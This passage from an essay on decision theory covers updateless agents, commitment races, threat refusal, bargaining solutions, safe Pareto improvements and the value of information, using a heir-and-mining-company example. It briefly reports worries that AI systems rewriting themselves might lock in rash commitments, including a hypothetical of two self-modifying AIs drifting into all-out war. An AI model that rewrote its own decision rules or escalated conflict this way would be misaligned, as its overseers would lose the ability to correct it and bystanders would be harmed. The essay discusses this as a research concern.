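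Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters less on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. Superrational cooperators can also lose out to other agents. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023) considers a population in which most agents follow updateless or similar theories and a few are causal decision theorists. The agents are paired at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and none can tell which kind of partner it has. The causal decision theorists do better, because they defect against partners who cooperate. One reader replied that this is not a special problem for updateless theories, since an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choices are correlated with theirs. That may be so, but a causal decision theorist in this population still has no reason to switch to an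 updateless theory.

### Values that refer to oneself

Dai lists another problem that bears directly on the pact. Some values are *indexical*, meaning they refer to the agent who holds them, as in "I want water for myself". He argues that an agent with such values will want to change them, which makes the values reflectively inconsistent. Suppose someone is about to be copied, and tomorrow one of the two copies will choose between taking $10 for itself and giving $30 to the other. Tonight she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either copy. A policy of taking is worth $5 to her and giving is worth $15, so she hopes the copy who chooses will give. But if that copy cares only about itself, it will take the $10.

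Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict because its utility function is defined over whole worlds and doesn't refer to a "me" whose referent can change. Dai points out that this assumes away indexical values, which humans seem to have.

One reader of his essay thinks rational agents can resolve the conflict. The reader argues that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is like putting off unpleasant tasks because one cares too much about today. In both cases, different versions of one person disagree and could negotiate. In another discussion, a contributor suggested that a smart enough agent would rewrite itself before observing anything, to maximize a weighted sum of its copies' selfish utilities. Another contributor pointed out that the agent might not know it had copies, or might be unable to change itself in time.

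The modest heir is in a similar position, although nobody has copied her. Before she knew her values, "what is good for me" covered both the expansive and the modest outcomes. Now it refers only to a modest woman with 50 units of water, and she may honestly say that she never cared about anybody else. If her values are self-regarding, she can admit that the pact was a good one and still think she gains nothing by keeping it. A value she could state without referring to herself, such as wanting the valley's water to go where people want it most, wouldn't change when she learned which type she was. She would then gladly keep the pact with the cousin, but she would also have needed a pact much less.

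### Whether updateless agents keep their decision rule

If the heir were an updateless agent, she would pay without a deposit or a court, as long as she stayed updateless. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove results about whether she would stay updateless under two versions of the theory.

The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Their first theorem shows that if the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it. The two policies therefore have the same payoff, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

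Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that fixes everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. The earlier version, UDT 1.0, picks the best action for one observation at a time, still using the prior. It can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might say $10 on heads only because it expects to say $10 on tails, even though saying $20 both times would pay more. Their second theorem assumes that such failures don't occur and shows that UDT 1.0 then doesn't want to modify itself.

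In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing which actions that procedure will select. The theorem allows only self-modifications that change a single response. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues consider this assumption a weakness of the proof, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

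All three results assume some version of fairness, which bargaining partners can violate. If the mining company refused to deal with anyone who followed an updateless rule, regardless of their behavior, the heir might do better to adopt a different rule. The results also show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change its rule, so it could be indifferent. They concern an agent that is already updateless. Armstrong's agent, which declines never-existence insurance and sees no reason to reconsider, may be just as content with its own rule.

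An agent can keep its rule and still use some of what it learns. Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, in which the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and decide whether to pay. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and treat the coin as fair.

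The heirs could apply the same distinction to early signs of their values. If the cousin decides whether to sign after both have noticed that she is always out planting, she can take her planting into account too. If he set his terms by considering every way she might have turned out, she should consider all those possibilities when she chooses her policy.

The theorems assume one utility function and one prior throughout. They apply to the heir if she keeps a single utility function that covers both of her value hypotheses and treats learning that she is modest as an observation. But if discovering her values replaces that function with a modest person's, the theorems no longer describe the agent who has to hand over the water. She would then need the deposit after all, and would have to pay it while still unsure of her values.

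## Which bargaining terms can be fixed while values stay open

The pact between the heirs works because neither knows what they want. The mining company already knows it wants cheap water, so it can commit to a demand today, while the heir would like several more years to think.

### Why bargainers race to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, and bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating.

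Suppose the heir and the company have to divide 100 units of water a year, and neither gets any if their claims add up to more than 100. If the company irrevocably claims 90 units, the heir's best response is to claim 10, since claiming more would leave her with none. If she had irrevocably claimed 90 first, the company would have settled for 10.

The order of moves here is the order in which the parties learn of each other's decisions, which can differ from the order in which they act. Suppose the heir works out, by thinking about mining companies, that this one will insist on 90 units. She will then want to adjust her own claim to that demand, even if the company hasn't written to her yet. A company that can predict this has a reason to make the demand. So each may do better by committing before it has thought much about the other. Kokotajlo points out that both would benefit from learning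 more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing early.

Each may also commit without knowing what the other has done. If both commit to claiming 60 units, their claims total 120 and both get nothing.

An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, because its policy covers every situation it can conceive of. Kokotajlo thinks his bullies and cowards have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, and he worries that AI systems able to rewrite themselves will do so while they still know too little. When he first learned about the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

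Becoming updateless doesn't guarantee that an agent will stand firm. If the heir starts out nearly certain that the company will claim 90 units whatever her policy is, the best policy by her prior is to take 10.

A reader of the essay objected that a commitment is useless unless the other party learns of it. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver gains nothing by throwing away his steering wheel if the other is wearing a blindfold. The heir could similarly avoid learning of the company's commitments by leaving its letters unopened. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is itself a commitment to act on one's prior beliefs. The heir would still be racing the company to commit first, and the two might still make incompatible commitments.

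### Why an undecided agent looks exposed

If the heir waits until she knows her values, she will probably have to respond to a demand that the company has already fixed. She will also find it hard to explain why 10 units aren't enough, because she doesn't yet know whether they are. A company that expects her to take the best deal available at each point can ask for a little more every year while she reflects.

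A firm bargaining policy is supposed to protect her from this by making such demands unprofitable, so that she can keep thinking about what she wants. But any term she fixes will leave her worse off in some situations, and how much worse depends on her values. She therefore has to ask how much each term relies on assumptions about those values.

### Refusing threats

Suppose the heir loses c by conceding to a threat, and the company makes such threats with frequency f against people who concede. If it carries out the threat she suffers a harm h, and it does this with frequency r against people who refuse. Refusing pays when

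c × f > h × r.

Suppose she loses 2 each time she concedes to a threat. Threats are made against those who concede with frequency 1, and carried out against those who refuse with frequency 0.05. If a carried-out threat does 10 in harm, her expected loss is 0.5 from refusing and 2 from conceding, so she should refuse. If the harm is 100, her expected loss from refusing rises to 5, so she should concede. She is indifferent when the harm is 40.

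How bad the harm is depends on the values she hasn't worked out. Losing the river might be a harm of 10 to a farmer who can drill wells and 100 to someone who loves the wild river. Her values also affect how bad it is to concede. If signing means allowing a dam, signing might be a harm of 50 rather than 2 to a lover of wild rivers, and refusing would be better for her even if losing the river is a harm of 100.

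Under each value hypothesis, she should refuse if h/c, the ratio of the harm to the loss from conceding, is less than f/r, which is 20 here. Rescaling a hypothesis's utilities doesn't change h/c, so if it is below 20 under every hypothesis, she can commit to refusing without assigning credences or finding a common scale. If it is below 20 under some hypotheses and above 20 under others, she needs both. For example, if the loss is 2 under both of two hypotheses and the harm is 10 under one and 100 under the other, all on the same scale, she should refuse only if she gives the larger harm a probability below one-third.

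The frequency of 0.05 is a guess based on the assumption that the company seldom pays to carry out a threat that has already failed. Derek Parfit examined this reasoning in 1984 by imagining people whose dispositions are visible to everyone. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, and a *threat-ignorer* always ignores threats made against him. In Parfit's example, a man on a desert island enslaves another by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself a threat-ignorer, and the threats stop. But one day the master forgets about the change and demands a coconut, and when the slave refuses, the bomb kills them both.

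Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to ignore that particular threat. Someone who favours updateless choice would disagree about the final refusal, but would still have to include the chance of such accidents in r.

Before it learned that the heir would refuse, the company might also have committed to punishing anyone who did, reasoning as she does that a firm policy is worthwhile because others will adapt to it. If this possibility raises r from 0.05 to 0.1, the harm at which she should start conceding falls from 40 to 20.

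She must also be able to recognize a threat. Parfit calls an announcement a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both parties, and a warning if it would be worse only for the person who receives it. If the company would profit from diverting the river whenever she refuses to sell, it is giving her a warning, and her refusal won't deter it. Whether something is a threat can also depend on her values. Closing the valley's only road might ruin her as a farmer, but she might welcome it if she turns out to care most about wildness.

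### Claiming a share of general-purpose resources

The heir could claim half the water now and decide later what to do with it. Making that claim assumes that she will want enough water and money to justify the risk of holding out, even though both are useful for many purposes.

Suppose the company offers her 10 units. If she holds out for 50, there is a probability b that negotiations fail and she gets nothing. If she is expansive, so that her utility is her share divided by 100, holding out is worth 0.5(1 − b) and accepting is worth 0.1, so she should hold out if b is below 80 percent. If she is modest, 50 units are worth 1 and 10 are worth 0.9, so she should hold out only if b is below 10 percent. If she is equally likely to be either, and both utilities are measured on a common scale, she should hold out if b is below one-third.

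An heir who accepts 10 units because a company threatens to walk away can therefore lose much more if her values are hard to satisfy than if they are modest. If she commits to holding out before she knows her values, she may take a large risk for water she hardly needs.

Someone who loves the wild river may fit neither description. If a river that has lost half its water is no longer wild, 50 units might be worth little more to her than none. Her claim would then be useful only if she could trade it for something she valued, such as protection for another river, and she might not accept another river as a substitute.

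### Matching cooperation

The heir could promise to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with her. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains how such a promise can work in a prisoner's dilemma when each player gives public instructions to a representative. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both players can tell their representatives to cooperate if the other's instructions are identical, and to defect otherwise. Neither player can then gain by changing their own instructions, because the other's representative would defect and they would get at most 2 instead of 3.

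To make this promise, the heir only has to know that she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but even that depends on her values. Suppose she and the company could each pay for half of a flood wall. If she is a farmer, they both benefit from building it, but if she loves the wild river, she would be matching the company's contribution to something she doesn't want.

The promise also doesn't specify how to divide the water. Many divisions are better for both parties than getting nothing, and each party could call its favourite the cooperative one.

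### Setting a limit and leaving the amount open

The heir could instead promise to take whatever she turns out to want, up to 60 units. The company could then rely on having at least 40 units, and she could wait to choose an amount until she knew more about her values. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study partial commitment of this general kind, in games where a leader can commit to a set of actions rather than a single one.

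The limit still rules out some values. Sixty units are plenty if her needs are modest, and may be enough for a farm, but they are too few if she needs all 100 to keep the river wild. Raising the limit would protect that possibility, but the company would have less water to count on and would presumably offer her less.

The company may also suspect that she will claim all 60 units regardless of what she wants, since claiming them is free. She could agree to pay a small fee for each unit above 50, so that the company wouldn't have to take her word for what she wants. An expansive heir would pay the fee if an extra unit was worth more to her than that. A modest heir has no use for the extra water, so she would stop at 50 unless she could resell it.

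### Leaving the division to an agreed procedure

Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that agents could commit to a method of reaching agreement. When they met, they would settle on a shared model of the world and then apply some accepted bargaining solution. The heir could commit to this without knowing her values, as long as she could supply them, or at least probabilities for them, when the agents bargained.

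She would still have to choose a solution. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares four common ones. In the table, a party's gain is how much better off it is than it would be if bargaining failed.

| Solution | What it selects | Does rescaling one party's utilities leave the result unchanged? | If more becomes available, is every party at least as well off? |
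|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of gains | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each party could gain | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | The largest possible gain for whoever gains least | No | Yes |
| Utilitarian | The largest total utility | No | No |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions look best for an agent who can't put her values on a common scale with anyone else's. Applying them still requires knowing how much she gains from different amounts of water, which she can't say yet. Kokotajlo thought the reader's suggestion might be reasonable but wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, because other commitments had seemed good to him and turned out to be dangerous.

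### What a rival must be able to predict

The company doesn't need to know the heir's values to be deterred by her policy, but it needs some idea of how she will respond. Suppose it gains 4 units if she concedes to a threat and loses 12 if she refuses and it has to carry the threat out. It will make the threat only if it thinks she is more than 75 percent likely to concede.

Suppose the agent would concede only if she were a farmer. The other party will then threaten her when it is 80 percent confident that she is one. If she has instead committed to refusing whatever her values are, the other party only has to judge whether she will keep the commitment, and a 25 percent chance that she will is enough to deter it.

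An open-valued policy is therefore most credible when the response is the same under every value hypothesis, and less credible when the response depends on years of private reflection. The heir can leave undecided how she will use her water without weakening her position much, but if she leaves undecided whether she will give in to threats, the company has a reason to test her.

Some promises are also easier to check than others. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose violation others can detect from what happens in the game. One example is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. The heir's promise to use no more than 60 units is similar, because a meter would show whether she had kept it. If she promised to take only as much as her idealized values required, nobody could check by looking at the river.

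### When the parties disagree about what is fair

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that sensible agents wouldn't fall into commitment races. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if refused. The reader, who thinks $5 is fair, would accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then expect slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by demanding more than the fair share, however early he commits to it.

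The heir could use the same rule. If she thinks 50 units is a fair share for the company and it demands 90, she would agree with a probability just below 5/9. The company would then expect just under 50 units, and she would expect about 5.6 rather than the 10 she would get by agreeing for certain. She gives up those 4.4 units so that the company has no reason to make the demand.

Kokotajlo accepted that an agent like this would avoid the problem, but wasn't confident that the AI systems people build will reason this way. Soto objected that the rule assumes the other party will adapt to it. The company could instead punish the heir according to how far her idea of fairness differed from its own, which would give her a reason to adopt the company's. Each party would then use the same argument to try to change the other. Soto doubts that advanced agents with different priors would all resolve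 this in compatible ways.

This rule can hurt both parties even when neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose the company sincerely believes that 60 units is its fair share, while the heir still thinks an equal split is fair. She will refuse about one time in six, and both will then get nothing.

Kokotajlo gives a more extreme example, in which two AI systems modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet many years later and end up in an all-out war.

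The two solutions can give different results even for a simple division of water. Suppose the company can use at most 50 units, the heir can use all 100, and each values every unit it can use equally. The Nash solution gives them 50 units each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so the heir gets 66⅔ units and the company gets 33⅓. If the heir has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the company to the Nash solution, they will claim a total of 116⅔ units of the 100 available.

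But if she could use only 50 units herself, both solutions would give an equal split. While her values are open, she can't tell whether committing to a bargaining solution will lead to a conflict with the company.

Stastny and colleagues call this kind of conflict *normative disagreement*, and they tested it with programs that learn to play games. In one game, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the highest total, and Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player. Deciding by a coin toss that both can see gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. So there are good arguments for all three.

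Separately trained programs typically cooperated when they played one another in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate. In unequal bargaining games such as Bach or Stravinsky, they did a little worse when they had learned to pursue the same idea of collective welfare, and much worse when they had learned different ones.

Stastny and colleagues then gave programs a set of acceptable welfare standards. Before punishing another player, a program would check whether that player was following a different standard, and if so, it might switch. Coordination failed only when the two programs' sets had no standard in common. But this flexibility made programs easier to exploit, because a program that accepted two standards would end up following the one its opponent preferred if the opponent accepted only that one.

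The heir would face the same problem if she accepted either bargaining solution and the company accepted only Nash. She would get 50 units instead of 66⅔, though still much better than nothing. If she expected this, she might shorten her list, and the company might do the same. The experiments also used small games in which each program knew the other's rewards, while the heir doesn't yet know her own.

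### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties may be able to make disagreement less destructive without agreeing on what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer define a *safe Pareto improvement* as a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original game would have. The players don't need to predict the original game's outcome.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. If both representatives demand the desert and send armies, they start a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their representatives not to use armies, but to treat conflicting unarmed demands as if they were as bad as the war. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does too.

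| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country A | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives still see payoffs of −3 when both make demands, so to them the new game has the same structure as the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives will play both games the same way, and that they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does. If both assumptions hold, the countries get the same results as before, except that a clash no longer leads to war.

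The heir and the company could do something similar. Suppose a clash between their claims would lead the company to divert the river into an old mine shaft. They could tell their lawyers to negotiate as though this would happen, but agree to leave the river where it is after a clash and take 30 units each. The lawyers would have to remain as worried about a clash as before, because they might make larger demands if they knew it was harmless.

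The heir can accept this without knowing whether she is a farmer or a lover of wild rivers, as long as either way she prefers the new outcome to losing the river. She doesn't need credences or a common scale. But if under some hypothesis she would rather have the river in the mine shaft, the change is no longer safe for her.

This guarantee excludes some bargains that both parties would accept beforehand, because a safe improvement can prevent waste but can't make the lucky party compensate the unlucky one. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which one player may get 4 while the other gets nothing. If each is equally likely to win, each expects 2. Both would be better off agreeing to take 3 each for certain, but that isn't a safe improvement, because whoever would have won 4 now gets only 3. The heir's pact with her cousin fails the same test, since she does worse under it if she is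 modest and he is expansive.

There may also be several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever one the others demand, provided that nobody could safely improve on it further. In many cases everyone would still benefit. Accepting the company's choice of improvement is easier for the heir than giving way over the division itself, because at worst she gains nothing from the change. Her instructions would also have to cover the case where the company took the same approach and neither side proposed anything.

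*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version in which computer programs bargain on the players' behalf. If the programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they replace it with one that is better for everyone, a step the paper calls *renegotiation*. The heir could commit now only to this step and leave her program's demands open. Both parties would need compatible renegotiation steps in place before their demands clashed.

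The company could still gain by committing early. If it had already claimed 90 units and the heir's representative would have accepted 10, there would be no clash to replace, and she would still get 10.

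## What an agent loses by committing before it has reflected

If the heir reflects while the mining company claims 90 units, she loses water. But by committing first, she may bind herself to terms that don't suit the values she turns out to have. Whether she should commit early depends on which loss is larger.

### The value of reflection

Suppose the heir can make one of two demands. Demand A, a guaranteed flow of water in summer, is worth 10 units to her if she cares about farming and 2 if she cares about the wild river. Demand B, that nobody builds a dam above the falls, is worth 2 if she cares about farming and 10 if she cares about the wild river. She thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and she measures the payoffs under both on a common scale. If she reflects first, she will make the right demand, but the company will already have moved, which halves whatever she can win.

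| What the heir does | Worth if she is a farmer | Worth if she loves the wild river | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Waits, then demands what she wants | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Commits to "A or B, as my values turn out" | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If she commits early, she loses the difference between what she could expect by choosing after reflection, if the company did nothing in the meantime, and what her early policy yields. This difference is the value of the information she goes without. Choosing after reflection would be worth 10, and committing to A loses 4 of that. Waiting loses 5 to the company, so committing to A is slightly better, even though she will regret it half the time. The conditional commitment avoids both losses.

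Four units is also the most she should give up to keep both demands open. If the company accepts the conditional policy in return for a 3-unit concession, she still expects 7. If it asks for 5 units, she should commit to A.

By Good's 1967 theorem, an agent dealing only with nature can't expect to lose by reflecting for free. Let e stand for a possible result of reflection, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of demand a given that result. The two ways of choosing are then worth

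choosing now: max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

choosing after reflection: Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e).

Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the expected value of committing now is the maximum of an average, while the expected value of reflecting first is the average of the maxima, which can't be smaller. For the heir, these values are 6 and 10. They would be equal only if a single demand were best whatever she learned.

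Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is just as correct relative to the evidence it uses. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

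Good's theorem concerns facts. To extend it to values, London and Mohseni must also assume that an agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after thinking more carefully. The heir meets this condition because she values A at 6 today, the average of 10 and 2. She gains from reflection because she can switch to B if A turns out to be worth only 2.

Reflection can also increase the value available to both sides. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and see only two options, splitting it or fighting over it. After some thought, the arborist realizes he wants the seeds, and the baker realizes he wants the rind. Suppose each values all of his own part at 10 and the rest at nothing. Cutting the orange in half gives each 5, but dividing it into seeds and rind gives each 10. If the baker had irrevocably claimed half the orange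 before reflecting, each would have ended up with 5 less. But both stop to think before either makes a claim, so the example offers little guidance to someone whose rival won't wait.

### When others respond to what one learns

Good's theorem doesn't apply to the heir, just as it didn't apply to the farmers awaiting a forecast, because someone else responds while she learns. The company acts while she reflects, which reduces each payoff of 10 to 5.

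More information can still hurt her, although the statistician Leonard Savage argued in the 1950s that it couldn't, because a person is "free to ignore the observation". Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses a game by Martin Osborne in which this freedom doesn't help. The second player can play safe or guess which of two equally likely states of the world is real. The first player can be trusting or cautious. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's, with one of Osborne's quantities set to ¼.

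| First player | Second player plays safe | Second player guesses right | Second player guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cautious | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, the second does best by playing safe, because guessing gets her only 1.5 against a trusting opponent and 0.375 against a cautious one. The first player can therefore be trusting, and both get 2. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows this, the second will guess right every time, so the first becomes cautious and the second gets 0.75. The second player would like to promise to play safe, but the first has no reason to believe her.

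Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues describe the same problem in a market with two water producers in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014). Suppose the price is 12 minus the total amount they sell, and they have no costs. If they choose at the same time, each sells 4 units and earns 16. If the second producer sees the first one's choice before making her own, the first sells 6, her best response is to sell 3, and she earns only 9. She can't credibly act as though she hadn't looked. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change gives a player more information but leaves that player worse off, unless the allowed changes are restricted.

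Schwarz gives an example in which the other party responds to whether the agent gathers information, regardless of what the agent would learn. A reliable predictor offers you a white box and a black box. If she predicted that you would check the weather before choosing, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. Suppose you think each prediction equally likely and follow causal decision theory. If you don't check, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do check, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by the odds you gave before checking.

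An agent with imprecise probabilities may have reason to avoid free evidence even when nobody responds to it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise. One such agent, Wheeler, would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup, but wouldn't sell one for less than 90.

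Suppose someone with these attitudes can pay 40 euros for a ticket worth 100 if a fair coin has landed heads. He should want it. After the final, before he has heard who won, a friend offers to tell him whether exactly one of "heads" and "Germany won" is true. Either answer would make heads as uncertain for him as a German win, with a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. If he is cautious, he would then turn down the ticket. He can foresee this before he hears the answer, so he has a reason not to listen. An heir who can say only that she is between 10 and 90 percent likely to be a farmer could have the same reason.

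### Values missing from the list

The conditional commitment did best in the heir's example because she had listed every value she might turn out to have. Now suppose there is a probability q that reflection reveals values she hadn't thought of. For example, after some years in the valley she might find that she cares most about the dark night sky. She would then want the company to turn off its floodlights (demand C), and A and B would be worth nothing to her. C would have been worth 10 if she had made it from the start, but would be worth 5 if she made it after waiting.

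Committing to A now yields 6(1 − q), and the conditional commitment yields 10(1 − q). Waiting still yields 5, because an heir who waits can demand whatever she discovers she wants.

| Probability of values she hadn't conceived of | Commit to A | Commit to "A or B" | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 8.33 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 |

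Waiting is better than committing to A when q exceeds 1/6, and better than the conditional commitment when q exceeds 1/2. The second threshold equals the share she loses by waiting. If the company's head start reduced what she could win by only a fifth, waiting would be better than the conditional commitment whenever q exceeded 1/5.

A conditional policy lets an agent act on information that she can foresee learning. If the heir commits to one, her losses come from possibilities she never thought of and ones she could have thought of but had no time to work through.

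In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) separates what an agent gains by thinking of a possibility from what it gains by learning whether the possibility is true. Suppose two states are equally likely. Preparing for one of them yields 10 in that state and nothing in the other, while the best compromise yields 8 in either. Someone who has thought of only one state prepares for it and averages 5. Someone who has thought of both compromises and gets 8, and someone who also learns which is true gets 10. Awareness is therefore worth 3 and information 2. If the best compromise yielded only 6, awareness would be worth 1 and information 4. Quiggin proves that the two values always add up to the same total, however good the compromise is.

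By this division, the heir loses 4 units from lack of information if she commits to A when q is zero. With the conditional commitment she loses 10q, all from lack of awareness. If she had thought of the night sky in time, she could have added a clause for it and avoided the whole loss, without knowing whether she would ever need the clause.

In practice, she couldn't add a clause for every possibility. If her values depended on the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, a complete list would have more than a million entries, too many to write by the end of the month. She may also have to make her demand before she has finished thinking. If the contract requires a verdict when hers is only 75 percent reliable, "A or B" yields 8 instead of 10.

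The usual formula can miss part of what the heir loses by stopping early. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) considers someone trying to open a safe that contains a secret worth a million dollars. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination reveals nothing about the secret, so the formula gives those digits no value, but they are valuable because they leave far fewer combinations to try. Similarly, a year in the valley might leave the heir's odds exactly even and still bring her much closer to an answer.

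She also has to put a number on discoveries that she can't describe. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that knows it may be overlooking something. The value of action a is

(1 − ξ(a)) × (the expected value by present beliefs) + ξ(a) × v*,

where ξ(a) is the weight the agent gives to the unforeseeable if it does a, and v* is its best guess at the value of a discovery that would make it abandon its present beliefs. The heir can use q for ξ, but she needs more than one v*. A surprise is worth 5 to her if she has waited and nothing if she has committed. If she used the same v* for both, the conditional commitment would always look better than waiting, however likely she thought a surprise was.

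Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that unawareness can also give information negative value for a single agent, because the agent misreads what its own changing awareness reveals. The heir therefore can't rely on Good's theorem even for the part of her reflection that nobody else responds to.

### Whether updateless agents need to fear information

Martín Soto argues that updateless agents face a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to more situations. But other agents may exploit this dependence, as the company does when it makes a demand because it expects the heir to adapt.

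One of Soto's examples uses the trillionth digit of pi. If an agent might face a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether this digit is odd or even, it has a reason not to let the digit affect what it does. But the digit might also be useful for something else. If the agent knew that its only other use was to answer a question on a quiz show, it could commit to working out the digit for the quiz and then forgetting it, and it would lose nothing. Usually, though, an agent doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts will help in them.

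The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in this description. In his view, an updateless agent responds to new information the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to avoid learning anything. He allowed an exception if some perverse agent punished it specifically for having learned something, but he thought the punisher would have to lose by doing so.

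Osborne's game supports much of this. The first player becomes cautious because caution gives her a higher payoff once her opponent knows the state. If the second player is updateless and the first player can tell, the second player can learn the state and still play safe, and both get 2. The second player can even do better by using what she knows. If she plays safe 55 percent of the time and otherwise guesses right, the first player expects 1.1 from trusting her, which is still more than the 1 from being cautious, and the second player expects 2.45.

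Soto agreed that an updateless agent can decide in advance to make a future action depend on information it gets later. But in his view, the agent has to use its prior to make this decision before it has the information, and no rule works for every prior. An agent with a bad prior may make its action depend on the wrong facts. Agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash, and end up in the commitment races described earlier.

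In the heir's example, Yudkowsky is right about A and B. Her past self would want her to find out which she prefers, and has told her what to do with the answer. Soto's reply matters for C, because her past self gave no instructions about the night sky. She could try to cover it with a general instruction to do whatever her past self would have wanted had she thought of it, but she would then have to work out what that was after learning about the night sky. Soto argues that this brings the problem back, because the procedure for deciding which information to use either depends on all the information, which lets others exploit it, or leaves some of the information unused.

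One reader suggested that information should never leave an agent worse off, because the agent can always fall back on what it would have done without that information. Soto answered that the agent must still decide in advance when to fall back, and may decide badly.

Greater intelligence may not solve this either. Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of oneself. A player who improves finds the copy no easier to beat, because it has improved too. Bargaining might be similar, since more capable agents would be better at finding agreements and also better at exploiting them. He also compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on a favourable bet. The average return is high, but gamblers who stake less tend to last longer. He admits that the comparison can also count against agents that keep adapting, because they may lose most of what they have to rivals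 who exploit them.

### Lizard World

A prior can also stop an agent from using anything it learns. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to act that way everywhere, including on Earth.

Suppose this agent is on Earth and faces the counterfactual mugging from earlier, where a policy of paying is worth $450 in expectation. The lizards would give $10,000 to an agent that refuses to pay. Under its prior, paying is worth ½ × $450 = $225 and refusing is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, so the agent refuses. It would still refuse after a lifetime on Earth, because it judges its policy by the odds it started with. If the reward were a million dollars, the agent would refuse even if its prior probability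 for Lizard World were only one in 2,000.

An agent needs a broad prior to learn, since it can't come to believe something to which it gave no probability. But a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds, and an updateless agent may spend its life obeying instructions from some of them. Demski concludes that such an agent probably won't learn, in the sense of acting on what it finds out. People who say that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging tacitly assume that nothing else in the prior interferes.

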